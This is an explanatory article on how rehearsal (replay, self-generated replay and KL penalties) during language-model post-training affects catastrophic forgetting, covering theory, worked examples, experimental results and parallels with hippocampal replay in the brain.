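# How rehearsal during post-training affects which capabilities a language model keeps

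## What are post-training, forgetting and rehearsal?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers train it in stages. The first and longest, pretraining, supplies most of its knowledge. The later stages, called post-training, prepare the model for use by teaching it to follow instructions, work through problems and decline some requests. Training on new material can weaken abilities the model learned earlier, which researchers call forgetting. The usual remedy is rehearsal, in which developers keep exercising old abilities while teaching new ones. Developers cannot rehearse every ability, and their choice of which ones to rehearse may affect which ones the finished model keeps.

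### The stages of training

Every stage adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The adjustments are based on a measure of error called the loss. In pretraining, the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The training program computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Each step is based only on the current batch, so nothing prevents it from raising the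 loss on other examples.

Pretraining trains a model on an enormous amount of text. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) trained a model with 375 billion weights on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications.

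Many developers then continue with the same next-token objective on selected text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. Developers call this midtraining when it is part of building the base model. Continued pretraining is the wider term, which also covers adapting an existing model to a new field, such as law, or to another language. Although the objective stays the same, continued pretraining carries the same risk of forgetting as post-training, and much of the evidence on rehearsal comes from it.

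Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of instructions and good responses instead of documents. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes how the model learns to raise the probability of the response, given the instruction. The amount of data varies widely. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) typically used 100,000 question-and-answer pairs for its small research models, whereas the K2 Team used 330 billion tokens for its largest model.

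Preference training uses comparisons between answers. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes two common methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first trains a separate reward model to predict human preferences, then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

In reinforcement learning more generally, the model produces its own attempts and training favours the ones that earn a high reward. The reward can come from human preferences, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code. The K2 Team's model worked in software sandboxes, used search engines and interacted with simulated users, and a verifier scored the outcome.

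The order of post-training stages varies between models. Ettinger and colleagues trained their reasoning model with supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. The K2 Team started with reinforcement learning, training five specialist copies of its largest model, then merged their weights and finished with supervised fine-tuning. The order determines which stages can undo the effects of others. Further training may follow alignment fine-tuning, the part of post-training meant to make a model follow instructions, be honest and refuse harmful requests.

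### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers knew early on that new learning disturbs old learning in a neural network, but some expected the damage to be mild. Hinton and colleagues conjectured in 1986 that learning a new task changes many weights a little, and that the effects of these changes on older tasks might mostly cancel out (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*).

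*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one. Once it answered all of them correctly, they taught it the 17 sums that contain a two. Within one to five learning trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of the old sums right. In an earlier experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with one set of adjectives and then with another, and they forgot the first set gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's forgetting catastrophic in contrast to this gradual loss.

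Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in networks trained on material in sequence. He also found that more training did not steadily improve the networks' ability to distinguish trained items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse.

Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network that forgets one task while learning the next can learn both if the trainer interleaves their examples, so a lack of room in the network does not explain these failures. Interleaving works because of how the gradients of old and new examples combine. Several researchers therefore tried mixing some old items into the new material, which they called rehearsal. They tested numerous ways of choosing the items, and French reports that all of them made the forgetting less severe. This finding concerns the total amount of forgetting, not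 which items the networks retained.

In 1995 Robins proposed pseudorehearsal, a way to rehearse when the old items are no longer available. He fed random inputs to a trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these pairs into the new training data. Although the inputs were random, the outputs gave a rough picture of the function the network had learned. Pseudorehearsal greatly reduced forgetting, but it worked less well than rehearsing the real items.

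### How researchers measure forgetting

The simplest measure of forgetting is performance before a stage of training minus performance after it. If a model scores 70% on a history test before fine-tuning and 64% afterwards, forgetting is six percentage points. A negative result means the model improved.

An average of this kind can hide changes in individual answers. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on medical questions and retested it on four unrelated tasks. Accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points, but 3.56% of the answers had gone from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. Cho and colleagues therefore also report retention, the share of initially correct answers that are still correct after training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) likewise counts the items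 that go from right to wrong, but corrects for guessing, because some of the correct answers a model loses on a multiple-choice test were lucky guesses.

Neither measure shows whether the knowledge has left the weights. French notes that Hetherington and Seidenberg had raised this point by 1989. They timed how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost, and often it relearned very quickly. This fast relearning, which psychologists call savings, indicates that a trace of the old learning remained. Later work found cases in which more was lost. Forgetting, then, means a fall in performance, and finding out whether the knowledge itself is gone takes a separate test.

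### Three forms of rehearsal

In modern practice, rehearsal can be any training signal that exercises an existing capability. The most common form is replay, in which the developer keeps a store of earlier examples, called the replay buffer, and mixes some of them into the new training set. The fraction they make up is the replay share. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay of general data the most widely adopted defence against forgetting when a model moves into a new domain. Developers often lack access to the old data, because few companies publish their pretraining data. Neuroscientists use "replay" for the reactivation of past patterns of brain activity, and *Replay in Deep Learning* (Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) compares the two.

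Self-generated replay avoids that obstacle by sampling the examples from the model itself before it trains further. It resembles Robins's method, except that a language model can write realistic text, whereas Robins had to use random inputs. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave a small instruction-tuned Llama model only the marker that opens a document. Its outputs included the beginnings of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. Using such samples while the model learned Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, almost entirely prevented forgetting, but the study measured forgetting only by accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Samples that look like documents may do less to preserve habits that appear only in conversation, such as refusing a request, and the model will get little direct practice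 at any skill that seldom appears in them.

A third approach adds a penalty that holds the model's outputs in place. The training program minimises

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × change in the old outputs,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers usually measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the old and new versions give every possible next token the same probability and grows as they move apart. Logit distillation is a close relative in which the model learns to reproduce the raw scores from which an earlier version computed its probabilities.

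It may look as if a penalty avoids the question of what to rehearse, but it does not. The program has to compare the two versions on some particular inputs, which van de Ven and colleagues call anchor points, and somebody must choose them. How best to do so is, they write, still largely an open question. (A penalty on changes to the weights themselves is different, since it exercises no particular capability.)

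The form of rehearsal also matters when the text stays the same, so a list of the texts in a replay buffer doesn't fully describe what a model rehearsed. In the Verilog experiment, Marek and colleagues used replay text from another model's pretraining corpus because Llama's own was not public. Ordinary next-token training on this text caused more forgetting than using no replay at all, while a KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated forgetting. They suggest that ordinary training made the model learn the unfamiliar text as another new task, whereas the penalty only kept its existing predictions in place.

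Developers can combine forms of rehearsal. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose post-training data is public. Jupiter-N's training mixture included some of that data, along with conversations and reasoning that the unmodified Nemotron had generated.

### Safety-relevant capabilities

A safety-relevant capability is a skill or disposition whose presence or absence affects risk. Developers want to keep some of these, including refusal of harmful requests, honesty, and calibration (how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right). Later training can damage them unintentionally, and *Jupiter-N Technical Report* lists misalignment and compromised safety as forms of forgetting. Robustness and default behaviours may be more fragile than knowledge. *CapTrack* (2026) examined post-training in law and medicine and found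 that they suffered most.

A developer may want a model to forget other capabilities, especially hazardous technical knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Rehearsal is a risk here because replaying unfiltered samples may accidentally preserve that knowledge, just as leaving refusals out of the replay data may accidentally cause the model to lose them.

It is also harder to show that a model has lost knowledge than that it has kept a behavior. A good set of tests can show that a model still refuses harmful requests. Low scores on a test of hazardous knowledge are much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the model may relearn the material quickly or may simply be refusing to answer. If it is refusing, it still has the knowledge, and later training that weakens the refusals will expose it.

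### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that changing what a model rehearses changes which abilities it keeps, even when the new training data and the amount of rehearsal stay the same. One could test this by training two copies of one model on the same new data, with the same settings and the same number of rehearsal tokens. One copy would rehearse arithmetic and refusals, and the other would rehearse history and code. If the hypothesis is right, each copy will keep more of what it rehearsed. If both copies lost the same abilities to the same degree, the hypothesis would be wrong, even if rehearsal had helped both of them.

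Cho and colleagues describe the amount of rehearsal and the choice of targets as separate design decisions. *Replay on Demand* (2026) presents a method for choosing both how much and what to replay while continued pretraining is under way.

Experiments need to separate the effect of rehearsal from the effect of learning less new material. In one test, Cho and colleagues kept the total at 256 examples and used self-generated replay for 59 of them. The worst loss on an unrelated task shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 percentage points, but the gain on the new medical task also fell, from 1.17 to 0.49 points. Some of the protection may have come from learning less new material, so the hypothesis requires the new data to stay the same.

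One rival explanation is that whether a capability survives depends mainly on how much a developer rehearses. An experiment by Qi and colleagues offers some support. They gave a 1-billion-weight model 50 billion tokens of continued pretraining, divided in various ways between mathematics and replayed general text, then fine-tuned it and tested it on school mathematics problems. It scored 19.27% with no replay, 16.21% with 1.6 billion tokens of replay, 21.01% with 8 billion (16% of the total), and 15.22% with 16 billion. The version with 8 billion tokens of replay also stayed ahead of the one without replay on general language performance throughout. The amount of replay therefore matters, but the mathematics score did not rise steadily with it. Since all the replay came from one general corpus, we can't tell from this experiment what a different selection would have done.

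The other rival explanation is that keeping a skill depends mainly on how strongly the model first learned it and how much it overlaps with the new task, rather than on rehearsal. French argued that catastrophic forgetting resulted largely from overlap between the network's internal representations of old and new material. The new task does matter in language models. Cho and colleagues trained the same model under the same settings, without replay, on either medical questions or a Chinese-language stance identification task. Accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems rose by about six points after the medical training and by about one point after the stance training.

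All three accounts could be partly true, but they imply different results for the two copies. If the amount of rehearsal determines which skills a model keeps, swapping one replay set for another of equal size should make little difference. If strength and overlap determine it, a researcher who knew the model and the new task could predict which skills would fade without seeing the replay data.

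## Why does training on old examples stop a network from forgetting?

Each training step lowers the loss on the current batch but also shifts the model's outputs on other inputs. Replay adds some old examples to the batch, so a shift that makes the model worse on them also raises the loss that training minimises. Skills similar to those in the replayed examples often benefit too. Skills unlike any in the batch don't get this protection, and replay can even make them worse.

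### Interference between gradients

Write g_new for the gradient of the loss on a new example and g_old for the gradient on an old one. A training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η·g_new. If the step is small, the loss on the old example changes by about

−η (g_old · g_new),

where the dot product multiplies the two lists of slopes entry by entry and adds up the results. When the product is positive, the two losses fall in similar directions, and a step that helps one example helps the other. When it is zero, the step leaves the old example alone. When it is negative, the step makes the old example worse, which researchers call interference.

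If the batch includes the old example as well, the step becomes −η(g_new + g_old), and the old loss changes by about

−η (g_old · g_new + |g_old|²).

The extra term is a square, so it always works to lower the old loss. Once it exceeds the interference, the old example improves.

If a model already handles an old example perfectly, its gradient on that example, g_old, is zero, so replaying the example does nothing at first. After a few steps on the new task, the model's answer to the old example has drifted slightly, g_old is no longer zero, and replaying the example starts to counteract the drift. Training settles where the gradients from the old and new examples cancel. If some setting of the weights suits both, training can settle there; otherwise it settles on a compromise.

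### A worked example

The following example can be solved by hand. A linear model has three weights, all zero. It multiplies each input number by the matching weight and adds the results to get its output. It has two old skills. Skill A is to answer 0 to the input (1, 0, 0), and skill B is to answer 0 to the input (0, 1, 0). The model does both perfectly because its weights are all zero. The new task, N, is to answer 3 to the input (1, 1, 1).

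Any three weights that add up to 3 solve N. Gradient descent on a problem of this kind ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses this known result throughout its analysis. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) describes the process as projecting the old weights onto the set of solutions to the new task.

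The solution nearest to (0, 0, 0) is (1, 1, 1). With these weights, the model outputs 1 for both old inputs, so A and B each have a squared error of 1. The weights (0, 0, 3) would have solved N without forgetting either skill, but training on N alone does not favor them.

Suppose the trainer replays A along with N. The first weight must then stay at 0 and the other two must add up to 3, so the nearest solution is (0, 1.5, 1.5). The network retains A, but the error on B has grown to 2.25 because the second weight now makes part of the change that the first would have made. If the trainer replays both A and B, only the third weight is free to change, and training ends at (0, 0, 3) with no forgetting.

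The table adds skill D, which is to answer 0 to the input (0.8, 0.6, 0). The trainer never replays D, but D overlaps with A and, somewhat less, with B.

| Replayed with N | Final weights | Squared error on A | Squared error on B | Squared error on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.96 |
| A | (0, 1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| B | (1.5, 0, 1.5) | 2.25 | 0 | 1.44 |
| A and B | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

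Replaying A preserves a different skill than replaying B, even with the same new data and the same amount of rehearsal, as the hypothesis predicts. The arithmetic proves only that such an effect is possible, since a language model has billions of weights and its skills overlap in ways that nobody can determine from a list of inputs. The example also shows that overlap and rehearsal are hard to separate as explanations, because the network retains more of D when the trainer replays the skill that D resembles more closely.

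Replay cannot fully preserve the old skills when no set of weights satisfies both them and the new one. Let C be the skill of answering 0 to the input (0, 0, 1), and replay it together with A and B. The three old skills now require every weight to be 0, but then the model answers 0 to N instead of 3. If the four squared errors count equally, training settles at (0.75, 0.75, 0.75), where the model answers 2.25 to N and has a squared error of about 0.56 on each old skill.

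### The replay loss

Replay fits the same formula as the penalty on changed outputs:

L = L_new + λ·L_replay,

where L_new is the next-token loss on the new data and L_replay is a loss on the replay text. Marek and colleagues compared two choices for L_replay. The first is the ordinary next-token loss, which amounts to training on the replay text as if it were new. The second is the KL divergence between the old model's predictions and the current ones. At each position in the text it equals

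Σ p_old(v) · log(p_old(v) / p_new(v)),

summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

At some position in the replay text, the old model might give "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "cat" 0.3. When fine-tuning begins, the new model is still a copy of the old one, so the KL divergence between them and its gradient are both zero. The next-token loss does have a gradient, and training on it raises the probability of whichever word the replay text has there. If that word is "cat", the loss is about 1.2.

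When the old model wrote the replay text, "dog" comes up 70% of the time and these pulls cancel out on average. Marek and colleagues show that the two losses then have the same expected gradient. The next-token version is noisier because its target at each position is a single token instead of a full set of probabilities. They attribute its slightly weaker results to this noise.

The pulls do not cancel in text from another source, which would explain why next-token replay of another model's corpus backfired in the Verilog experiment.

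The KL penalty and next-token replay gave similar results when the replay text came from the right source. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics with λ set to 10. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting of the general text, and next-token replay led to slightly more. With LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, the model learned less mathematics and forgot more than with standard fine-tuning.

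A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, but it slows training. In experiments with small models, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss on the new data was inversely proportional to the learning rate. With replay, the models forgot little even at a high learning rate.

### Why penalties on the weights do less

An older approach leaves the outputs alone and holds the weights near their previous values. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known version. It adds a penalty of

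(k/2) · Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²,

where θ_i is a weight, θ_i* is its value before the new training, ω_i is an estimate of its importance to old tasks, and k sets the overall strength. In the worked example this would succeed. Skills A and B depend only on the first two weights, so a penalty on changing those two would lead training to (0, 0, 3).

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, argue that the method fails for facts in language models. They analysed a transformer (the standard design for language models) simplified to a single layer. Part of it works as a table recording how strongly each token, such as a surname, supports each possible answer. Training moves the entries towards values that reflect how often tokens and answers occur together in the training text. If all of that text is new, the final values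 depend only on it, and the old associations eventually disappear.

In this model, a weight penalty preserves what a token has taught only if every entry for that token counts as important. Wang and colleagues argue that this does not happen when a model stores so many facts in its weights. They conclude that weight penalties slow forgetting without changing where it ends. Replay changes the end point, because it changes the frequencies themselves. If α is the share of new text, the entries move towards

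(1 − α) × old frequencies + α × new frequencies.

Suppose the old text always linked a surname with mathematics and the new text always links it with law. If replayed old text makes up 10% of the training data, the network will link the surname with mathematics a tenth of the time instead of never.

To test the theory, the researchers invented 120,000 people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. They put 100,000 of the people in the pretraining data and the other 20,000 in the data for continued pretraining. In multi-layer models, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that were important for earlier training, slowed the early loss of old facts but didn't change how much the models had forgotten by the end. A very strong penalty sometimes damaged the model's knowledge further.

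The theory uses a much simplified model. It has one layer, gives answers one token long, and learns attention (the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token counts towards a prediction) much more slowly than associations. Penalties can also prevent forgetting in principle. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues note that in linear regression a penalty can eliminate forgetting if it records the importance of every pair of weights. For a model with a billion weights, that would mean storing about 10^18 numbers. EWC keeps one number per weight, which is practical but loses the information about how weights work together.

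None of this counts against the KL penalty, which acts on outputs.

### Replay without stored data

In a toy experiment, Marek and colleagues eliminated forgetting with self-generated replay, without storing any old examples. They trained a model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn, all with three-digit numbers: adding, reversing the digits, sorting the digits, and adding modulo 1,000 (keeping only the last three digits of the sum). Under ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed with each new one. In the replay run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task, sampled problems and answers from the copy, and trained the model on these along with the new task.

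The toy model had been trained only on these tasks, so its samples covered everything it could do. But 10,000 samples from a general model will probably include no examples of a skill that appears in only one in a million of its training documents.

Instruction-tuned models pose a further difficulty because developers usually compute the loss only on the assistant's responses, so the model may never learn to write realistic user prompts. It is also unclear how to collect prompts that cover everything the model knows. For these reasons, Marek and colleagues gave Llama only the opening marker of a document in the Verilog experiment. That experiment used about 200,000 Verilog examples and was their only one with a model of a billion weights. Most of the others used models with at most 46 million weights.

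Another option is to prompt the old model with pieces of the new text. Wang and colleagues chose the pieces that received the most attention, on the theory that these contain the most specific information, and trained on what the old model wrote in response. They tested this on the invented biographies with a 160-million-weight model, using a training mixture that was half replay. Afterwards the model got the first token right for 56% of the old facts, compared with 19% when they picked the prompts at random. Comparable models had scored about 95% straight after pretraining, so the model still forgot a lot even with the better method.

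These results probably differ from the near-perfect ones of Marek and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. General knowledge tests and average loss measure broad abilities, which many different samples help preserve. The biographies contain about half a million separate facts from pretraining, and a sample about one invented person does little to help the model remember another's birthday. Self-generated text may also pass on traits of the old model that nobody reading the samples would notice.

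### Limited capacity

The worked example failed when a third old skill left no weight free for the new task. A fourth weight would have solved this if N had a fourth input that the old skills did not use. Marek and colleagues found a similar limit in language models.

Researchers pretrained two models with 6 million weights each on English and Spanish text, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The model pretrained on less text improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. The model pretrained on more text could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty, λ, determined the tradeoff between the two.

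They cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. A model with 6 million weights can therefore hold roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes, and 100 billion tokens of pretraining are more than enough to fill it.

In a wider set of runs, every model trained with a weak penalty reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot severely. Under a strong penalty, the smallest and longest-trained models failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, though adding replay reduced forgetting more than adding weights did. However, spare capacity was inferred from model size and loss, and the amount of information the weights held was not measured.

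The choice of rehearsal data matters more when a model has little spare capacity. A model with plenty can in principle keep everything its developer rehearses, while in a full model each protected skill takes capacity from something else. Developers sometimes train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight because small models are cheap to run, so those models should be the most sensitive to the choice. The choice still matters when a model has spare capacity. The three-weight model had room for A, B and N together, but B still got worse when the trainer replayed only A.

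### Tokens that the new data never uses

Some forgetting has a more specific cause. The last layer of a language model holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary, called its output embedding. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of this vector with another vector, h, that represents the context, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient for the output embedding of token t is

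(p_t − 1)·h if t is the correct next token, and p_t·h if it is not,

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to t. A training step therefore pulls the correct token's embedding towards the context and pushes all the others away. In a Korean corpus most English words are never the correct token, so nothing offsets the pushes against them.

Each push is tiny because p_t is tiny. But Adam, the usual algorithm for updating weights, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so small gradients that always point the same way still produce nearly full-size steps. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced a large part of forgetting to this drift. They trained several models on Korean text and froze one group of weights at a time. In five settings, with models up to 1.4 billion weights, freezing the output-embedding weights with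 the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting and did not reduce the learning of Korean. Freezing weights with equally small gradients in the body of the network removed less than 3%.

Token counts in the new data can partly indicate how much a model will forget. Han and colleagues calculated what share of the correct tokens in their tests of old material appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For a model with 410 million weights, the share was 34% when the new data was mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. The average loss on old material rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. The shares predicted the order of these increases, but not how much larger the increase would be for Korean.

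Replay helps here by making the missing tokens correct again some of the time, but presumably only the tokens that occur in the replay text. Han and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no old data, which is to raise ε, a small constant in Adam's divisor, for the output layer alone. This keeps tiny gradients from turning into large steps. It removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, which included models of up to 12 billion weights; in the eighth, training was unstable at the usual learning rate. Combining the two remedies removed more of the forgetting than either alone. With a 500-million-weight Qwen model learning Korean, 1% replay removed 28% of the forgetting, raising ε removed 70%, and doing both removed 80%. With a 1-billion-weight OLMo model, the figures were 38%, 43% and 74%.

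This mechanism better explains forgetting when a model is trained on a new language than when it is fine-tuned for alignment in English. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two models on English instructions, which introduce little new vocabulary, freezing the output embeddings reduced forgetting by less than 3%. Most of the damage was in the body of the network. Freezing the relevant layers there also reduced what the models learned, because the same weights stored both old and new abilities.

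### How much replay is enough?

The lowest widely quoted figure is 1%. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained models of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. They then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text with replay shares between 0 and 5%, for 1,500 runs in all. One formula predicted the results closely:

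rise in pretraining loss = A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E.

D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of weights, p is the replay share, and the other symbols are constants fitted for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of fine-tuning data and decreases with model size. Replay has the same effect in the formula as multiplying N by 1 + B·p.

B varied widely. With the fitted constants, 1% replay divides the main term by about 2 when the new text is Wikipedia, by about 4 for scientific papers, and by about 28 for a set of mathematics problems very unlike the pretraining text. A little replay thus helped most when the new data was most different. The amount of replay had little effect on how well the models learned the new text.

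The formula describes the average loss on pretraining text, and a rare skill contributes almost nothing to that average. A 1% replay share could therefore keep the average steady while the skill disappears. Bethune and colleagues also used fairly small fine-tuning sets, of at most 30 million tokens, and replayed text from the original pretraining corpus.

Other experiments needed more replay. When Han and colleagues trained on Korean, 1% replay did not prevent most of the forgetting. On the invented biographies, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on old facts was 56% when their generated replay made up half the mixture, 50% at a fifth, and 22% at a tenth.

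Published replay percentages can also refer to different totals. Qi and colleagues describe the ideal amount of replay as around 5%. The 8 billion replay tokens in their best mixture were 5% of the 160 billion tokens on which they had pretrained the model, but 16% of the mixture itself.

The right share of replay data depends on the model, the new data and the skills the developer wants to keep. *Replay on Demand* adjusts this share during training, but its method can respond only to forgetting that raises the loss on the available replay data.

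### Effects on the new task

Replay takes up training time that could go to new material, and in image classification it often slows new learning. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) reports that very large replay buffers reduce forgetting but leave the network less able to learn new classes. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning*, taught a network 20 image tasks in sequence. Just after the network learned the last task, its error on that task was 1.01 without replay and 1.27 with the largest replay buffer.

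Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found the opposite in language models. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from the target subject, and varied how much general web text they mixed into the final stage. They shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps constant. They calculated that, to match the loss achieved with the best replay share, a model without replay would have needed 1.87 times as much target data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code.

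The benefit of replay depended on how rare the target material had been in pretraining. When Kotha and Liang moved three-quarters of the code data into the earlier stage, replay in the final stage no longer helped and sometimes hurt. They suggest that replay helps with scarce data by slightly steadying the first steps of fine-tuning, which can be unstable, and by making the model less likely to overfit a small set of examples.

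The effect also appeared in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Replaying general instruction data raised its accuracy on web navigation by up to 4.5 percentage points, from 32.9% without replay. Replaying general text while the model learned Basque raised its accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2 points. In these tests, the replayed data was added to the new data, so the runs with replay also used more computation.

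Two replay sets may therefore differ in how much they help the new task, so a test of selective rehearsal has to measure new learning as well as forgetting.

### When replay increases forgetting

A little replay can be worse than none. In the worked example, replaying A alone raised the combined error on A and B from 2 to 2.25. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues proved that this can happen even under conditions that look favourable. Their models are linear and have more weights than any one task can determine. The data contains no noise, a single setting of the weights solves every task, and training continues until the model fits all the new and replayed examples exactly.

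Their worst case uses three examples. The first task contains x1 and x2, and the second contains only x3. Learning x3 disturbs x2 but leaves x1 alone, because x1 and x3 do not overlap. Replaying x2 corrects the error there but introduces one on x1, which overlaps with x2. When x1 also occurs in nearly all the earlier tasks, average forgetting with replay stays high however long the sequence of tasks grows, whereas without replay it would shrink towards zero.

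Replaying old examples can increase forgetting even when they are chosen at random. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues constructed pairs of tasks for which this happens on average. The effect depends on each task's free directions, in which the weights can move without changing the task's answers. With two tasks, forgetting is worst when the angle between their sets of free directions is near 45 degrees, and it is small when the angle is close to 0 or 90. Replay removes some of the free directions during the second task. If the angle was small to begin with, a few replayed examples can widen it towards 45 degrees, and more are needed to widen it beyond that point, where forgetting starts to fall.

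They also identify cases in which replay is harmless. Replay cannot increase forgetting if there would have been none without it, as when the tasks do not overlap at all. It also does not increase forgetting on average when the smallest angle between the two sets of free directions is at least 45 degrees.

Small neural networks showed the same pattern. In one test, Mahdaviyeh and colleagues taught a network to tell handwritten 0s from 6s, then 1s from 7s. Replaying two old examples increased forgetting, and replay began to help only with four or more. When the network learned 0s against 1s and then 6s against 7s, replay reduced forgetting at every amount they tried. Which example they replayed also mattered. When a network learned ordinary digits and then digits rotated by 45 degrees, replaying a single 4 reduced forgetting by about 3%, while replaying a single 5 made little difference.

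He and colleagues find a related result for linear models with spare capacity. When tasks are similar and noise is low, forgetting first falls and then rises as replay increases. Part of the rise comes from how they define forgetting, as the change in error since the model first learned the task. If the two tasks are identical and free of noise, then according to their formulas, the final error on the old task falls steadily as replay increases. Measured forgetting rises in that case only because the error on the first task started lower.

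Even replaying all the old data doesn't always prevent forgetting. In *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) analysed a small network that learns a series of two-way classification tasks, where each input combines a useful signal with random noise. They proved that the network can forget an early task under full replay if the noise it memorises from later tasks outweighs the early task's signal. Replay can also help the network learn a task it first learned badly, provided that later tasks share enough of its signal. Their analysis suggests teaching tasks with strong signals first.

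No one has shown that a large language model meets these theorems' exact conditions, and replay sets for such models usually contain far more than a handful of examples. But the theorems imply that replaying too narrow a set can protect those examples while pushing the error onto their close neighbours. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues compare this with retrieval-induced forgetting in people, in which recalling some members of a category makes the others harder to remember.

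## How does the brain choose which memories to replay, and what happens to the rest?

Animals keep learning throughout their lives without losing most of what they learned before, and many neuroscientists think replay is part of the reason. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus, a brain structure that supports memory for places and events, repeats patterns of activity from earlier experience. It repeats some experiences much more than others, and researchers have found several factors that predict which ones. In one experiment, researchers disrupted the replay of a single memory and then tested whether the animal still had it.

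### Replay in the hippocampus

Most of the evidence comes from electrodes in rats' brains. Some hippocampal neurons, called place cells, each fire when the rat is in a particular spot, so running along a track sets them off in a fixed order. Later, while the rat rests or sleeps, the same cells often fire in that order again, about 20 times faster than during the run. Researchers can work out which track the hippocampus is replaying by recording from dozens of place cells at once.

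Many replays coincide with sharp-wave ripples. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (Widloski and Foster, 2025) describes a ripple as an oscillation of 100 to 200 cycles a second that lasts about a tenth of a second, during which neurons across several brain regions fire together. This synchronous firing is well suited to changing the connections between neurons, so researchers have linked ripples to consolidation, in which a fragile new memory becomes a lasting one. Replay also happens while an animal is awake and busy with a task, and *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) discusses a range of functions it might serve.

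### A fast store and a slow one

In 1995 McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed a reason why a brain would need replay. According to their complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus records individual episodes quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly extracts general knowledge from many episodes. If the neocortex learned a new episode all at once, it would overwrite older knowledge, much as McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot the sums it had learned earlier. Instead, the hippocampus stores the episode and reactivates it many times, interleaved with older material, so that the neocortex can learn it in small steps.

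Saxena, Shobe and McNaughton (2022), in *Learning in deep neural networks and brains with similarity-weighted interleaved learning*, raise two problems with this account. The brain doesn't have access to all its old data, and it doesn't have time to go through everything it knows after each new event. The neocortex might solve the first problem by generating old examples itself, much as in Robins's pseudorehearsal. Because time is limited, replay also has to be selective.

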